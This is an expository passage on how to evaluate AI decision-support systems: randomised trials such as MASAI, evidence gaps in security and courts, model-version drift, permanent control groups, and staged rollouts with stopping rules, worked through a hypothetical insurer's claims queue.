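According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, MASAI is the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. Computer security has even less real-world evidence. Only a small subset of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues surveyed in May 2026 offered evidence from real operations, and most of the representative studies on linking related alerts into a single incident used public benchmark data or simulations.

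Even the evidence from real operations is mixed, and includes evidence from vendors and a measurement study that changed nothing about the analysts' work. Of the examples they name, Ndichu and colleagues describe one, a study of Microsoft's Security Copilot, as a randomised trial. Members of the survey team wrote some of the core studies and had colleagues without a conflict of interest rate them. Companies may also run trials that they never publish, so the survey covers only evidence that outsiders can check.

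Research on courts has a similar gap. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds that researchers know little about how judges respond to AI advice or how their responses vary. It concludes that such tools have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Primary care has stronger evidence, with large randomised trials of both the AI stethoscope and AI Consult. Those trials compared assisted clinicians with unassisted ones, but didn't let the machine decide alone, which would hardly have been acceptable for patients. They therefore can't show how the machine alone would compare with either group.

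### When a result expires

A trial tests one version of a model, with particular staff and a particular mix of cases, and its results may not hold when these change. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in software engineering in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*. Tests check a program under assumptions about the conditions in which it will run, and those assumptions become outdated as software, hardware and working procedures change. In one of their examples, a program passes its tests and runs well until an update to other software reduces the memory available to it. They recommend writing down important assumptions, monitoring them and keeping a record of each version. For the insurer, these assumptions would include the model version, the escalation threshold, the reviewers' experience and workload, and the types of claim in the trial.

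Overrides raise accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce, so the same reviewers can improve one model's accuracy and reduce a better model's. If the reviewers of the insurer's queue correct 80% of the model's errors and wrongly override 5% of its right recommendations, they would raise accuracy from 80% to 92% with the present model, but lower it from 96% to 94.4% with a better one.

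MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, two radiologists would read more of the mammograms showing these cancers if the newer version were used. The two versions gave the top score to similar shares of interval cancers, 45.0% and 44.5%. The update looks harmless and may be an improvement, but the comparison can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

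Repeating the trial after every major change would give the clearest answer, but trials are slow. MASAI's final results appeared almost five years after the first women joined. An organisation whose supplier updates a model several times a year can't wait that long, so it might reserve full trials for changes that alter who makes the decision.

A small permanent control group gives continuous evidence instead. Each day, the insurer could let ten randomly chosen claims from its queue of 480 skip review, and investigate them afterwards. This would cost about $280 a day in lost net benefit, plus the cost of the investigations. After 20 working days the insurer would have 200 claims, enough to estimate the model's error rate in the queue to within about 5.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect the jump from 80% to 96% accuracy, but not a change of two or three points.

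Where skipping human review would be dangerous, the control group can receive a person's decision made without the machine's advice, as in Dane County. The county stopped randomising after two and a half years, as planned. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a memo that every eligible defendant in custody would have a printed assessment from 3 January 2020. The final report came four years later and found no effect on outcomes.

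A staged rollout limits harm while evidence accumulates. The insurer could give a new model 500 claims, then 2,000, then all of them, with a written rule for stopping. If the insurer's current error rate is 2.1%, an equally good model would make 10 or 11 errors on average in the first 500 claims. A rule to stop at 20 errors would halt that model less than 1% of the time. It would halt a model with twice the error rate only about 60% of the time, so passing the first stage doesn't prove that a model is safe. To count the errors, someone also has to investigate all 500 claims, which takes 75 hours at nine minutes each.

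The insurer should fix the number of checks in advance. If it tests for a difference at the usual 5% significance level after each of five stages, it has about a 14% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Testing at the 1% level at each stage keeps that chance below 5%.

Stopping rules work only for harms that appear quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises MASAI's interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Screening had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and 1.5% of women in each group had received a false alarm. The analysis would have revealed a sharp fall in detection, but not how many cancers the software and the radiologists had both missed, because those cancers took up to two more years to be diagnosed.
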